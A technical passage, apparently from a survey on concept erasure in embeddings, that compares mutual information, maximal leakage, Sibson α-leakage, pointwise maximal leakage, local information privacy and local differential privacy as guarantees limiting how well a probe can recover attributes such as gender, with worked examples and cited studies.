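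The researchers then removed gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion, in six categories, from embeddings of online comments in the Jigsaw dataset. The paper calls the comment embeddings GPT-4 representations, but they came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model. On GloVe, the researchers' method leaked less than all the others. On both datasets, it preserved about as much information as FaRM, KRaM and DCA, measured by how well a neural network could reconstruct the original embeddings. On the comments, a toxicity predictor trained on the erased embeddings also had the best balance of fairness and accuracy. The paper shows these results in graphs and gives no leakage figures in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to state precisely.

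These results carry a certificate only in the artificial case, where the designers know the distributions and the proof applies. For the real embeddings, they estimated the distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each sample and adds up the bumps, so the proof covers only the estimated distributions. They then measured the remaining leakage with one type of probe, a neural classifier, which yields only a lower bound on I(C;Z). Neither the proof nor the measurement gives an upper bound on the true leakage.

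The proof does still imply something conditional. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the total variation distances between the true and estimated distributions of X in the two groups. The eraser turns both estimates into exactly Q, and passing two distributions through the same eraser can't move them further apart. Each true group's outputs are therefore within δ₀ or δ₁ of Q, so

TV between the groups in Z ≤ δ₀ + δ₁.

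The two errors would have to add up to at most 0.1 to guarantee that no probe exceeds 55% accuracy. The comment embeddings have 3,072 dimensions, and the experiments don't show that a kernel estimate is anywhere near that accurate.

The assumption that groups don't overlap is also strong, because it means the original X determines C. That is reasonable for a list of words, each with one gender label and one vector. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give word embeddings as their example. If the list and the word frequencies are fixed, a designer can calculate the leakage exactly. But a short biography could belong to a man or a woman, and when the same x occurs in both groups, x doesn't determine which group's coupling the eraser should use. A finite sample tends to hide this problem because almost every text has its own vector, so the groups look separate even if the populations overlap.

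### Neural solvers and the 2026 work on perfect privacy

When X has too many values to list, variational solvers train a neural network as the eraser and replace each mutual information with a bound that another network can compute. *Data Privacy and Utility Trade-Off Based on Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2021) does this for both utility and leakage, using an estimator that computes a lower bound. A lower bound is suitable for utility but not for leakage, because an eraser's true leakage can exceed the budget even when the estimate is within it. Asoodeh and Calmon add that the variance of such estimators can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Some estimators can even violate the data processing inequality.

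Training can use an upper bound instead. Let r be any fixed distribution over outputs, and let q be any decoder that gives probabilities for X after seeing both Z and C. Then

I(C;Z) ≤ average of D(P(z|x)‖r) + average of −ln q(x|z,c) − H(X|C).

The first term is at least I(X;Z), and the other two together are at least −I(X;Z|C), so the sum is an upper bound on the leakage. A designer can estimate the first two terms from the eraser, the decoder and labeled data. The last term, H(X|C), depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. But nobody knows its value for text embeddings, and without it the bound can't be computed or serve as a certificate.

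Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026), in *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, raise related objections to an earlier variational framework. Its training optimises substitute bounds whose relation to the original problem is unclear, it isn't guaranteed to converge, and it doesn't directly handle exact constraints such as I(C;Z) = 0. Their formulation adds a task variable Y, such as profession, and maximises I(Y;Z) while requiring I(C;Z) = 0 and I(X;Z) ≤ R. In the four-point example, this would favour the sensible matching over the useless one. R caps the information Z carries about X, whereas the funnel sets a minimum for it.

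With a task variable Y, perfect erasure needs the stricter condition that some change in beliefs about X alters the distribution of Y but not that of C. If the limit R is loose enough not to matter, the problem reduces to a linear programme. For tighter limits, Zhong and colleagues developed an algorithm that splits the problem into blocks and updates them in turn. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, it converges to a first-order solution, which satisfies the usual calculus conditions for an optimum but may not be the global one. Like the 2014 greedy algorithm, the algorithm requires finitely many values and a known joint distribution.

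### An average-case design problem

Even when that distribution is known, a solution of the funnel carries only the guarantees that follow from its mutual information, including the previous section's limit on an adversary's average gain. Suppose again that X consists of a balanced binary concept C and an independent part W, and set the required utility 0.0069 nats above H(W). By the lower bound above, every eraser that meets this requirement leaks at least 0.0069 nats about C. One optimal eraser releases W along with the rare disclosure of C from the previous section, and another releases W along with the label flipping. The funnel's objective does not distinguish between them, although only rare disclosure reveals anyone's value of C with certainty.

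The funnel is therefore a way to choose an eraser, and it can use measures other than mutual information. Asoodeh and Calmon argue for replacing mutual information, partly because it is mainly justified when there are many independent samples, whereas some alternatives directly measure how well someone can guess from a single output. They keep the structure of the problem but use other measures for leakage, utility or both. *Privacy-Utility Trade-offs Under Multi-Level Point-Wise Leakage Constraints* (2026) instead gives each output its own leakage budget, which may be zero for some outputs.

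A stricter privacy measure usually reduces utility. *An Algorithm for Enhancing Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in the Privacy Funnel* (2024) considers a designer who has a limit on mutual information but enforces it through the lift, the factor by which an output changes the probability of a secret value. Mutual information is the average of the log of the lift, so limiting the lift for every output leaves part of the allowed mutual information unused and sacrifices utility. The paper proposes a measure of intermediate strictness to recover some of that utility. But if the designer wants to protect each person, the unused part is not wasted, because using it could mean revealing C outright in a few cases.

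## What does maximal leakage guarantee about the best possible probe?

Researchers judge a probe by how often it guesses correctly, while mutual information averages changes in belief. Maximal leakage measures guessing directly, as the log of the largest factor by which seeing Z can raise anyone's chance of a correct guess. Issa and colleagues developed it for side channels such as the timing of keystrokes in an encrypted session, where an eavesdropper can test a guessed password by trying to log in. For the concept channel, maximal leakage is the best balanced accuracy any probe can reach, expressed on a different scale.

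### The guessing game

The designer doesn't know what the adversary wants to guess. The definition therefore allows any target U that has finitely many values and depends on Z only through C. U can be C itself or a function of C, including one that involves extra randomness. Without Z, the best strategy is to name the most common value of U. Maximal leakage compares this blind guess with the best guess from Z, for the target that benefits most:

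L(C→Z) = max over U of ln [ P(correct guess of U from Z) / P(correct blind guess of U) ]

If L is at most ℓ, seeing Z multiplies the chance of guessing any such target correctly by at most e^ℓ. The designer's choice of eraser affects this factor but not the chance of guessing correctly without Z.

Without random targets, the definition would miss some leaks entirely. In the illness example from the section on mutual information, 1% of people are ill and Z contains the diagnosis with 22% of labels flipped. Even someone labeled ill is probably healthy, so the best guess about everyone is "healthy", with or without Z. Z doesn't make any other deterministic function of the diagnosis easier to guess either. Yet a probe that outputs the label in Z has a balanced accuracy of 78%.

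We can expose this leak by randomly dividing the healthy people into 99 subgroups, each with 1% of the population, and letting U be a person's subgroup, or "ill" if the person is ill. A blind guess of U is right 1% of the time. An adversary who sees Z can guess "ill" when the label is "ill" and otherwise name any one healthy subgroup. Each guess is made and correct in 0.78% of cases, so the adversary is right 1.56% of the time. Seeing Z makes a correct guess 1.56 times as likely, so maximal leakage is at least ln 1.56 ≈ 0.44 nats.

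### The closed form and its proof

Searching over all possible targets looks hopeless, because even a binary secret can require targets with arbitrarily many values. But Issa and colleagues proved that the answer has a simple form:

L(C→Z) = ln Σ max over c of P(z|c), summed over z.

We find the highest probability that any value of C gives each output, then add these up. For continuous Z, we integrate the highest density instead. In the illness example, the sum is 0.78 + 0.78 = 1.56, so the target above was already the best one.

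One half of the proof shows that no target can do better. After seeing z, the best guess is the u with the largest joint probability P(u,z), so the total chance of being right is the sum of these maxima over z. Because U is linked to Z only through C,

P(u,z) = Σ P(u,c) P(z|c) ≤ P(u) × max over c of P(z|c),

where the sum is over c. Taking the best u for each z and adding over outputs shows that the chance of a correct guess is at most

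[ Σ max over c of P(z|c) ] × max over u of P(u).

The last factor is the chance of a correct blind guess, so dividing by it leaves the sum in the formula.

For the other half, Issa and colleagues construct a target U that reaches this limit. Let p be the probability of the rarest value of C. They split every value into pieces of probability p, with a smaller piece left over if p doesn't divide it exactly, and U is the piece that occurs. A blind guess of U succeeds with probability p. A full-sized piece of value c occurs together with output z with probability p × P(z|c), so the best guess after seeing z adds p × max_c P(z|c) to the probability of success. Summing over outputs and dividing by p gives the same sum as before.

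The splitting also explains why P(c) doesn't appear in the formula. Once the values are split into equally likely pieces, a piece of a common value is no easier to guess than a piece of a rare one. Maximal leakage depends on P(c) only through which values have nonzero probability.

### From leakage to balanced accuracy

If all k values of C are equally likely, there is nothing to split and the best target is C itself. The best probe then guesses correctly with probability (1/k) Σ max P(z|c). Therefore

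L(C→Z) = ln(k × best balanced accuracy), or best balanced accuracy = e^L / k.

For a binary concept, the sum of the larger of P₀(z) and P₁(z) is 1 + TV, so

L(C→Z) = ln(1 + TV).

A proof that L is at most 0.02 nats would thus limit every probe to 51% balanced accuracy, including probes that nobody has trained. For two groups, a bound on total variation would give a guarantee at least as strong and be no harder to prove. Maximal leakage has the advantage of working the same way for any number of groups.

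*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) describes probes that predict a patient's recorded race from the representation a language model produces when it reads clinical text. The test set has equal numbers from each of five categories, so chance is 20%. It reports the leak as the difference between the probe's accuracy and 20%. If maximal leakage were certified to be at most 0.1 nats, no probe could exceed 22.1% accuracy on such a population. A probe with a true accuracy of 30% would prove that maximal leakage is at least ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 nats.

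The same certificate limits the difference between any two of the five groups. e^L is the sum, over values of Z, of the highest probability that any group assigns to that value. This is at least the same sum taken over only two groups, which equals 1 plus the total variation distance (TV) between them. So the TV between any pair is at most e^L − 1, or 10.5% for 0.1 nats, and no classifier that uses Z alone can select two of the groups at rates further apart than that.

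If the groups differ in size, a probe's ordinary accuracy is at most e^L times the share of the largest group. Issa and colleagues also show that, for any target, seeing Z adds at most 1 − e^(−L) to the chance of a correct guess, which is 9.5 percentage points when L is 0.1 nats.

### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose the erased embedding is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Because the means are equal, no linear predictor can achieve a lower log loss than a constant one, so the embedding meets the standard for linear erasure. LEACE would leave these data unchanged.

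The two densities cross at ±1.36, so the best probe predicts the narrow group if z lies between these points and the wide group otherwise. It correctly classifies 82.6% of the narrow group and 49.7% of the wide one, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. TV is 0.32 and maximal leakage is ln 1.32 ≈ 0.28 nats. A linear classifier can make only one cut, but it still reaches 58% by cutting at 1.36, since equal means prevent it from improving log loss but not accuracy.

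The leak grows quickly with the number of such coordinates. With ten independent ones, a probe that thresholds the sum of their squares has a balanced accuracy of 93%. Maximal leakage is then 0.62 nats, close to the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even though every coordinate still has mean 0 in both groups.

Xiao and Khisti (2019), in *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms*, analysed a case where equal means are enough to prevent leakage. They started with two normal distributions with different means but the same standard deviation, and shifted each group towards the other within a limit on the average squared change. The shift that minimises maximal leakage also minimises the best guesser's accuracy, since both depend only on how far apart the means are. When the limit is large enough for the means to meet, the distributions coincide and nothing leaks.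 But the method uses each person's label to choose the shift, so it can't run on unlabelled text.

### Bounding the eraser instead of the concept

These calculations need P(z|c), which nobody has for real embeddings. Maximal leakage satisfies a data processing inequality, so the leakage of the representation channel is an upper bound:

L(C→Z) ≤ L(X→Z).

The right-hand side depends only on the eraser and the set of possible inputs. For the eraser in the first section that swaps "nurse" and "surgeon" a quarter of the time, it is ln(¾ + ¾) ≈ 0.41 nats. The leakage about gender is 0.26 nats in collection A and 0.05 nats in collection B. A designer who knew neither collection could certify that the leakage is at most 0.41 nats.

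For a binary concept, this gives the same 75% ceiling as the TV argument did. With more than two possible inputs, the ceiling can be looser than the one from TV. For example, suppose an eraser takes a number between −1 and 1 and adds normal noise with standard deviation 1. Its maximal leakage is ln(1 + 2/√(2π)) ≈ 0.59 nats, which limits the best balanced accuracy for a binary concept to 90%. The largest TV between the output distributions for any two inputs is 0.68, which gives a tighter limit of 84%. The limit from maximal leakage is looser because maximal leakage also covers targets with many values, such as the exact input.

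Issa and colleagues point out that adding any amount of independent noise to an unbounded real number gives infinite maximal leakage. The designer must therefore clip the embedding or otherwise restrict its range before adding noise. A deterministic eraser's leakage is the log of its number of possible outputs, so the bound is also useless for LEACE. Even in these cases, the leakage about the concept itself, L(C→Z), is at most ln k.

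### What happens if the adversary changes the game?

Issa and colleagues tested several variations of maximal leakage and found that its value stays the same. These variations matter because a guarantee about one guess at one fixed target might fail against a more flexible adversary.

The bound of e^L holds even if an adversary chooses what to guess after seeing Z, because the proof bounds the gain for each output separately. Seeing z raises the chance of guessing any target by at most a factor of max P(z|c) / P(z), and the average of these factors over outputs is e^L. The bound also holds if the adversary gets several attempts, as with a password. Ten guesses with Z succeed at most e^L times as often as the best ten guesses without it. The same bound applies when a guess only has to come within a certain distance of the truth, as with a home address.

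The result also covers adversaries who value some correct guesses more than others. For any gain function that is never negative, Z multiplies the best expected gain by at most e^L. The restriction to non-negative gains matters for the adversary from the section on mutual information, who gains 1 for a correct exposure, loses 100 for a false one and can stay silent. Without Z, this adversary does best by staying silent, for a gain of 0, and multiplying 0 by e^L still gives 0. Adding 100 to every payoff makes them all non-negative, but silence is then worth 100. With rare disclosure, e^L is 1.01, so the theorem allows the expected gain to rise to 101, the same as with perfect knowledge, although it actually rises by only 0.01. A factor of 1.01 is therefore a strong guarantee for a probe's accuracy but puts no useful limit on this adversary's gain.

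### How it compares with mutual information

Maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information. Let r(c,z) = P(z|c) / P(z), so that I(C;Z) is the average of ln r. The average of a log is at most the log of the average, and replacing r by its largest value for each z can only increase it:

I(C;Z) ≤ ln(average of r) ≤ ln Σ P(z) max r(c,z) = L(C→Z), where the maximum is over c.

Since the right-hand side doesn't depend on how common the values of C are, it bounds the mutual information for every population with the same concept channel. In the illness example, the mutual information is 0.0070 nats when 1% of people are ill and 0.166 nats when half are. Both are below the maximal leakage of 0.44 nats. Bellare and colleagues wanted this type of guarantee for encrypted messages.

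Maximal leakage also ranks Smith's two channels correctly, whereas mutual information made the nine-bit channel look slightly worse. Both channels are deterministic, so the maximal leakage of each is the natural log of its number of outputs. The divisibility channel has 2⁶¹ + 1 outputs and leaks 42.3 nats, while the nine-bit channel has 2⁹ and leaks 6.24.

No fixed multiple of mutual information can serve as an upper bound on maximal leakage. Issa and colleagues prove this with label flipping, whose maximal leakage for an error rate q is ln(2(1 − q)). As q approaches ½, this falls in proportion to the distance ½ − q, but mutual information falls with its square. At an error rate of 49%, maximal leakage is 0.0198 nats and mutual information 0.0002, about a hundred times less. At 49.9%, the ratio is about a thousand. For a balanced binary concept, a tiny mutual information does still imply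 a small maximal leakage, because Pinsker's inequality gives

L(C→Z) ≤ ln(1 + √(2 I(C;Z))).

But guaranteeing that no probe exceeds 51% accuracy requires proving either that L is at most 0.0198 nats or that I is at most 0.0002 nats. An estimation error of 0.001 nats would matter far more for I.

### A scale between the two measures

Log loss leads to mutual information and the error rate leads to maximal leakage. Liao, Kosut and colleagues (2018), in *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, connected them with a parameter α. Their adversary assigns a probability to every possible value and pays a loss that depends on p, the probability given to the true one:

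α-loss = α/(α−1) × [ 1 − p^((α−1)/α) ].

As α approaches 1, this becomes the log loss −ln p. As α goes to infinity, it becomes 1 − p, the chance of guessing wrongly. Maximal α-leakage measures, on a log scale, how much Z helps an adversary with this loss, again for the most favourable target. For α above 1, Liao and colleagues proved that it is the largest value, over all distributions of C, of a quantity called Sibson mutual information:

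I_α(C;Z) = α/(α−1) × ln Σ [ Σ P(c) P(z|c)^α ]^(1/α),

where the inner sum is over c and the outer one over z. The bracket, with its exponent, is a type of average of P(z|c) that gives more weight to large values as α grows. In the limit it is simply the largest value, and the formula becomes the one for maximal leakage.

At α = 1, the measure is ordinary mutual information for the actual distribution of C. There can be a jump here, because just above 1 it approaches the mutual information for the worst-case distribution. In the running examples, the worst case is a balanced concept, so for them there is no jump:

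| α | Rare disclosure | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mutual information) | 0.0069 nats | 0.0069 nats |
| 2 | 0.0083 nats | 0.014 nats |
| 10 | 0.0096 nats | 0.057 nats |
| ∞ (maximal leakage) | 0.010 nats | 0.111 nats |

The columns start equal and end a factor of eleven apart. The values for rare disclosure barely change, because most of its outputs reveal nothing at any α. The values for label flipping rise steeply, because a weak hint improves guesses but hardly reduces log loss.

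Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2026), in *Sibson α-Mutual Information and its Variational Representations*, argue that Sibson's version should be the standard among several competing generalisations of mutual information. They list its main properties, including that it satisfies a data processing inequality and never decreases as α grows. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a two-parameter extension that also includes local differential privacy. The choice of α makes little difference for some design problems. Liao and colleagues show that one mechanism is optimal for every α above 1 if all of X is sensitive and every release must stay within a fixed distance of the original.

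### Training representations against a guesser

Sibson mutual information increases with α, so its value at any finite α is a lower bound on maximal leakage. Xiao and Khisti's second method trains an autoencoder against a classifier and uses a finite-α approximation as the privacy objective. On the image collections MNIST and FERG, they report privacy equal to or better than that of earlier methods based on mutual information. The approximation may be a good training objective, but because it is only a lower bound, a small value doesn't certify that maximal leakage is small.

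*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) applies α-loss to learned representations. An encoder alters the data within a distortion limit to make a sensitive attribute hard to predict, while an adversary learns to predict it. If the adversary is optimal and uses α-loss, the encoder's task is to minimise Arimoto mutual information, a relative of Sibson's measure. At α = ∞, this amounts to minimising the accuracy of the best guesser.

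Their experiments use only log loss, and they leave the tuning of α to future work. Because they drew the artificial data from known 32-dimensional normal distributions, they could calculate the best guesser's exact accuracy. The trained encoder came within about 0.7 percentage points of the theoretical optimum. On the UCI Adult census data, a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from about 85% to 66%, which is the share of men in the test data. Accuracy at predicting a high salary fell from 84.5% to about 82%.

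When 66% of people are men, Z can leak a lot about gender even if no classifier is more accurate than always guessing "male". Suppose Z contains a mark that appears for every woman and for 51.5% of men. Men and women are then equally common among people with the mark, so using it doesn't raise accuracy above 66%. But balanced accuracy can reach 74%, maximal leakage is 0.40 nats, and an employer who rejects everyone with the mark would select 48.5% of men and no women.

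Kairouz and colleagues justify their objective by arguing that Arimoto mutual information reaches its minimum only when the representation is independent of the attribute. The example shows that this is false at α = ∞, where the measure is zero despite the leak. Maximal leakage avoids the problem because it doesn't use the actual group sizes. Kairouz and colleagues also measured fairness directly and found salary classifiers with at least 79% accuracy whose selection rates for men and women were almost equal, but this is evidence only about those classifiers.

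### Maximal leakage is still an average

Maximal leakage takes the worst case over targets and over values of C, but it averages over outputs:

e^L = Σ P(z) × [ max over c of P(z|c) / P(z) ].

The bracket is the factor by which a given output can improve a guess. For rare disclosure of a balanced concept, the factor is 2 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, so the average is 1.01 and the leakage is 0.010 nats. For label flipping, the factor is always 1.118. Rare disclosure is therefore much safer by this measure, although it is the only one of the two that reveals anyone's concept value with certainty.

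Issa and colleagues deliberately assume in their threat model that a designer tolerates outputs that reveal the secret if those outputs are sufficiently improbable. That may be reasonable when an attacker listens in on one session. It is harder to defend for a published collection of embeddings, where an event with 1% probability happens to thousands of people.

A bound on maximal leakage does limit how many people this can affect. Ding, Farokhi and colleagues (2025) show in *α-leakage Interpretation of Rényi Capacity* that Sibson mutual information is a generalised average of the leakage of single outputs, and use this to bound the probability that an output leaks more than a chosen amount. For maximal leakage, a simple argument gives a sharper bound. The factor for a single output is never below 1 and averages e^L, so the share of outputs with a factor of t or more is at most (e^L − 1)/(t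 − 1). Complete certainty about a balanced binary concept corresponds to t = 2, so at most a fraction e^L − 1 of outputs can reveal it outright, and rare disclosure reaches this limit exactly.

However, the bound doesn't show whether any such outputs exist. An eraser that discloses gender in 11.8% of cases and otherwise outputs a blank would expose about 118,000 people in a collection of a million biographies, yet it has the same maximal leakage as label flipping, 0.111 nats. Mutual information does distinguish the two, at 0.082 nats for this eraser and 0.0069 for label flipping. To rule out such exposures, a designer has to bound the factor for every output separately.

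## How do guarantees for every single output differ?

By Bayes' rule, the ratio r(c,z) from the previous section is also the factor by which seeing the output z changes the probability of c:

r(c,z) = P(c|z) / P(c) = P(z|c) / P(z).

Maximal leakage averages the largest of these factors over outputs. Three stricter guarantees limit the factors separately for each output that can occur.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define the pointwise maximal leakage (PML) of an output as

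PML(z) = ln max r(c,z), with the maximum over c.

The concept channel satisfies ε-PML if the pointwise maximal leakage is at most ε for every output z. This means that no output can raise the probability of any value of the concept C by more than a factor of e^ε.

Local information privacy (LIP) also limits how far an output can lower a probability. In the version that Jiang, Li and Tandon (2018), in *Context-aware Data Aggregation with Localized Information Privacy*, proposed, every c and z must satisfy

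e^(−ε) ≤ r(c,z) ≤ e^ε.

Local differential privacy (LDP) compares the values of C with each other instead of with the average. For every output z and any two values c and c′,

P(z|c) ≤ e^ε × P(z|c′).

Privacy engineers usually apply LDP to the representation channel, where the inputs are texts or embeddings. In this section the inputs are the values of the concept, so all three conditions constrain P(z|c). PML and LIP also depend on how common each value is.

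PML is defined by the same guessing game as maximal leakage, but the guess is made after seeing one particular output. Saeidian and colleagues prove that allowing any non-negative gain function gives the same number. An earlier measure for single outputs considered only guesses of the secret itself, and its inventors dropped it partly because it could be negative. In the illness example, where 1% of people are ill and 22% of labels are flipped, seeing the label "ill" lowers the chance of guessing the diagnosis correctly from 99% to 96.5%, so the earlier measure is negative for this output. The output's PML is 1.24, because it raises the probability of illness from 1% to about 3.5%.

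### Two channels with the same maximal leakage

Saeidian and colleagues use a concept with three equally likely values to show what averaging hides. The first three rows give the probabilities of outputs 1, 2 and 3 for each value.

| | Revealing channel | Symmetric channel |
|---|---|---|
| Value 1 | 1, 0, 0 | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Value 2 | ½, ½, 0 | ⅙, ⅔, ⅙ |
| Value 3 | 0, ½, ½ | ⅙, ⅙, ⅔ |
| Maximal leakage | 0.69 | 0.69 |
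| PML of outputs 1, 2, 3 | 0.69, 0.41, 1.10 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |

For both channels, the largest entries in the three columns add up to 2, so maximal leakage is ln 2 and the best probe is right two times in three. But output 3 of the revealing channel occurs only for value 3, so an observer who sees it knows the person's value for certain. This happens to one person in six. With the symmetric channel, an observer can never be more than two-thirds sure of a person's value.

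Saeidian and colleagues suggest treating the leakage of a random output as a random variable. A designer can then limit its maximum, its tail or its average, depending on the application. Limiting maximal leakage corresponds to limiting the average of e^PML. For the revealing channel, this average is ½ × 2 + ⅓ × 1.5 + ⅙ × 3 = 2.

### From the strictest guarantee to the weakest

For the same ε, each of these guarantees implies the next:

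ε-LDP ⇒ ε-LIP ⇒ ε-PML ⇒ maximal leakage ≤ ε ⇒ I(C;Z) ≤ ε.

Jiang and colleagues prove the step from LDP to LIP. The overall probability P(z) is a weighted average of P(z|c′) over all values c′. Under ε-LDP, each term of that average lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε times P(z|c), so the average does too. That is the condition for LIP. Dropping its lower limit leaves ε-PML. If no output has a factor above e^ε, the average factor can't exceed e^ε either, which limits maximal leakage to ε. The previous section proved that mutual information is at most maximal leakage. (Much tighter bounds on mutual information are available for LDP when ε is small.)

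How much these steps matter depends on what the user of the certificate cares about. For a balanced binary concept, a certificate with ε = 0.1 allows the following:

| Quantity certified to be at most 0.1 | Best balanced accuracy | Greatest certainty about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 72.0% | 100% |
| Maximal leakage | 55.3% | 100% |
| PML | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| LIP | 54.8% | 54.8% |
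| LDP | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Moving from maximal leakage to PML adds protection for each person but doesn't tighten the limit on a probe's accuracy. An employer who worries only about unequal selection rates therefore has no reason to adopt the stricter measure.

The running examples show the same divide. For each guarantee, the table gives the smallest ε that the mechanism satisfies.

| | Rare disclosure | Label flipping |
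|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| Maximal leakage | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| PML | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| LIP | infinite | 0.13 |
| LDP | infinite | 0.24 |

When rare disclosure reveals that someone is a woman, the probability of "woman" doubles from 50% to 100%, so the PML is ln 2. The probability of "man" falls to zero, so neither LIP nor LDP holds for any finite ε. Under label flipping, each output raises one probability from 50% to 55.88% and lowers the other to 44.12%. The PML is then ln(0.5588/0.5), LIP is ln(0.5/0.4412) and LDP is ln(0.5588/0.4412).

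All three guarantees for single outputs reverse the ranking given by maximal leakage. Saeidian and colleagues also prove that mutual information is at most the average PML. Both equal 0.01 × ln 2 for rare disclosure, but for label flipping the average PML is sixteen times the mutual information.

### Which guarantees can be converted back?

A designer who has proved one of the weaker guarantees may be able to recover a stronger one at a larger ε. From LIP to LDP this always works. Jiang and colleagues write the ratio that LDP limits as a product:

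P(z|c) / P(z|c′) = r(c,z) × 1 / r(c′,z) ≤ e^ε × e^ε.

So ε-LIP implies 2ε-LDP. The product also splits the LDP value of label flipping, 0.236, into 0.111 from the largest rise and 0.125 from the largest fall.

PML implies LDP only when it is small enough. Saeidian, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Information Density Bounds for Privacy*, give the condition, and the reason is simple. If no value's probability can rise by more than e^ε, then the values other than c contribute at most (1 − P(c)) × e^ε × P(z) to the overall probability of z. The rest must come from c itself, which gives

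r(c,z) ≥ [ 1 − e^ε (1 − P(c)) ] / P(c).

This lower limit is above zero for every c only if ε < ln(1/(1 − p)), where p is the share of the rarest value. Any PML below this threshold also gives a finite LDP, but above it some output may rule out a value completely. The threshold is 0.69 for a balanced binary concept, 0.105 for ten equally likely values, and 0.010 for an illness that affects 1% of people.

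In the other direction, knowing the group sizes makes LDP more informative. A channel that satisfies ε-LDP has

PML ≤ −ln( p + (1 − p) e^(−ε) ).

For a balanced concept and the LDP of label flipping, the right-hand side is 0.11, which equals the mechanism's PML. The advantage disappears as one value becomes rare. The labels with a 22% error rate have a PML of 0.44 when half of all people are ill and 1.24 when 1% are, while their LDP is 1.27 in both cases. When nearly everyone has the same value c′, P(z) is almost equal to P(z|c′), so PML compares nearly the same two probabilities as LDP. A mechanism satisfies ε-LDP exactly when it satisfies ε-PML for every distribution in which all values of C occur. LDP is therefore the natural choice for a designer who doesn't know how common the concept will be where someone later uses Z.

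A bound on an average does not give a similar bound for every output. If the probability of disclosure in the first running example shrinks from 1% towards zero, mutual information and maximal leakage also shrink towards zero, but PML stays at 0.69, and LIP and LDP stay infinite.

### Does it matter if an output rules a value out?

LIP and LDP rate leakage as unlimited if even one value of the concept can never produce one of the possible outputs. Saeidian and colleagues called this overly pessimistic in 2022. Suppose the concept is which of 100 equally likely authors wrote a text, and there are 100 possible outputs. Author 1 never produces output 1 but is equally likely to produce any of the other 99, while each of the other authors is equally likely to produce any of the 100. Someone who sees output 1 can exclude author 1, but the probability of each remaining author rises only from 1%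 to 1.01%. The PML of this channel is 0.010, whereas LIP and LDP rate its leakage as unlimited, the same as for publishing the author's name.

They also argued that a separate limit on how far probabilities can fall might be unnecessary, since it had no clear operational meaning in their framework. Probabilities add up to one, so a large fall in the probability of a common value must raise the probability of other values, and PML captures this increase.

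The 2024 paper, which shares several authors with the earlier one, supplied the missing meaning by considering an adversary who wants to avoid a cost instead of making a gain. It defines the pointwise maximal cost of an output as the log of the largest factor by which seeing that output can reduce the adversary's expected cost. This equals the maximum over c of ln P(c)/P(c|z), so bounding it is exactly the lower half of LIP. In the example, a journalist who wants to report that author 1 did *not* write the text runs a 1% risk of error without Z. After output 1 the risk is zero, so it has fallen by an infinite factor. Saeidian and colleagues prove that a channel satisfies LDP for some finite ε exactly when both its PML and its pointwise maximal cost are bounded.

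The choice of guarantee makes little difference for gender, because ruling out one of two values reveals the other. It matters for concepts with many values, where it depends on whether ruling out a value is harmful. An eraser that hides authorship can usually let an output rule out one candidate in a hundred, but this may not be acceptable when hiding which of several suspects sent a message, since clearing one narrows suspicion to the others.

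### Designing an eraser under PML

PML has a practical advantage over mutual information when someone has to find a good eraser. The condition P(z|c) ≤ e^ε P(z) becomes, in terms of the eraser's own probabilities,

Σ P(z|x) [ P(x|c) − e^ε P(x) ] ≤ 0, summed over x, for every z and c.

Each such condition is linear in P(z|x), so the permitted erasers for a fixed set of outputs form a polytope. In the privacy funnel, by contrast, the set of erasers with enough utility isn't convex.

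Grosse, Saeidian and Oechtering (2023), in *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, studied the case in which X itself is the secret. They showed that some corner of the polytope is always optimal for a broad class of convex utility measures that includes mutual information. The best mechanism never needs more outputs than there are inputs, and a linear programme can find it for any distribution and any ε. When ε is below ln(1/(1 − p)), they also give a formula for the best mechanism. For a balanced binary secret, that mechanism is label flipping, apart from the names of the two outputs, so label flipping is the most informative release possible under a PML limit of 0.11.

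PML allows more freedom than LDP, which can preserve useful information. Saeidian and colleagues compared a numerically optimised PML mechanism with randomised response, the standard LDP mechanism, which reports the true value with some probability and otherwise a random different one. They tested a three-valued secret under three distributions, and the optimised mechanism kept more mutual information at the same PML in every case. For concept erasure, however, the designer must know P(x|c) even to write down the constraints.

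### A ceiling on PML

An output can't raise the probability of a value c above 1, so it can't multiply that probability by more than 1/P(c). PML is therefore at most ln(1/p), where p is again the share of the rarest value. For a balanced binary concept the maximum is about 0.69, and both rare disclosure and an eraser that publishes everyone's gender reach it.

A PML certificate therefore can't be interpreted without the distribution of C. A value of 0.69 permits complete disclosure of gender, but for a concept with a thousand equally likely values, it lets an observer's confidence in any value rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Even a PML of 0.6, which is below the ceiling of 0.69 for gender, lets an observer become 91% sure of someone's gender.

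### Why Gaussian data require a failure probability

LIP and LDP have no ceiling, and for many ordinary distributions they are infinite. Suppose the erased embedding is a single number, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean −0.05 for men and +0.05 for women. The best probe is only 52% accurate. But the ratio of the two densities is

P₁(z) / P₀(z) = e^(0.1 z),

which has no upper limit. LDP and LIP are therefore infinite, and PML gets arbitrarily close to its ceiling of 0.69. Moving the means closer together doesn't help unless they coincide. The same problem arises for any two different normal distributions, including those with equal means and unequal spreads, because the log of their density ratio is a non-constant polynomial in z.

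Yet the outputs responsible for this never appear in practice, because an observer becomes 99% certain only if z is 46 standard deviations from the centre. Saeidian and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2024 paper for a bounded secret with added Gaussian noise. The pointwise maximal cost has no finite limit, but large values are extremely improbable.

Researchers therefore use versions of the guarantees with a small failure probability δ. Under (ε,δ)-LDP, every event A and any two values of C must satisfy

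P(Z in A | c) ≤ e^ε × P(Z in A | c′) + δ.

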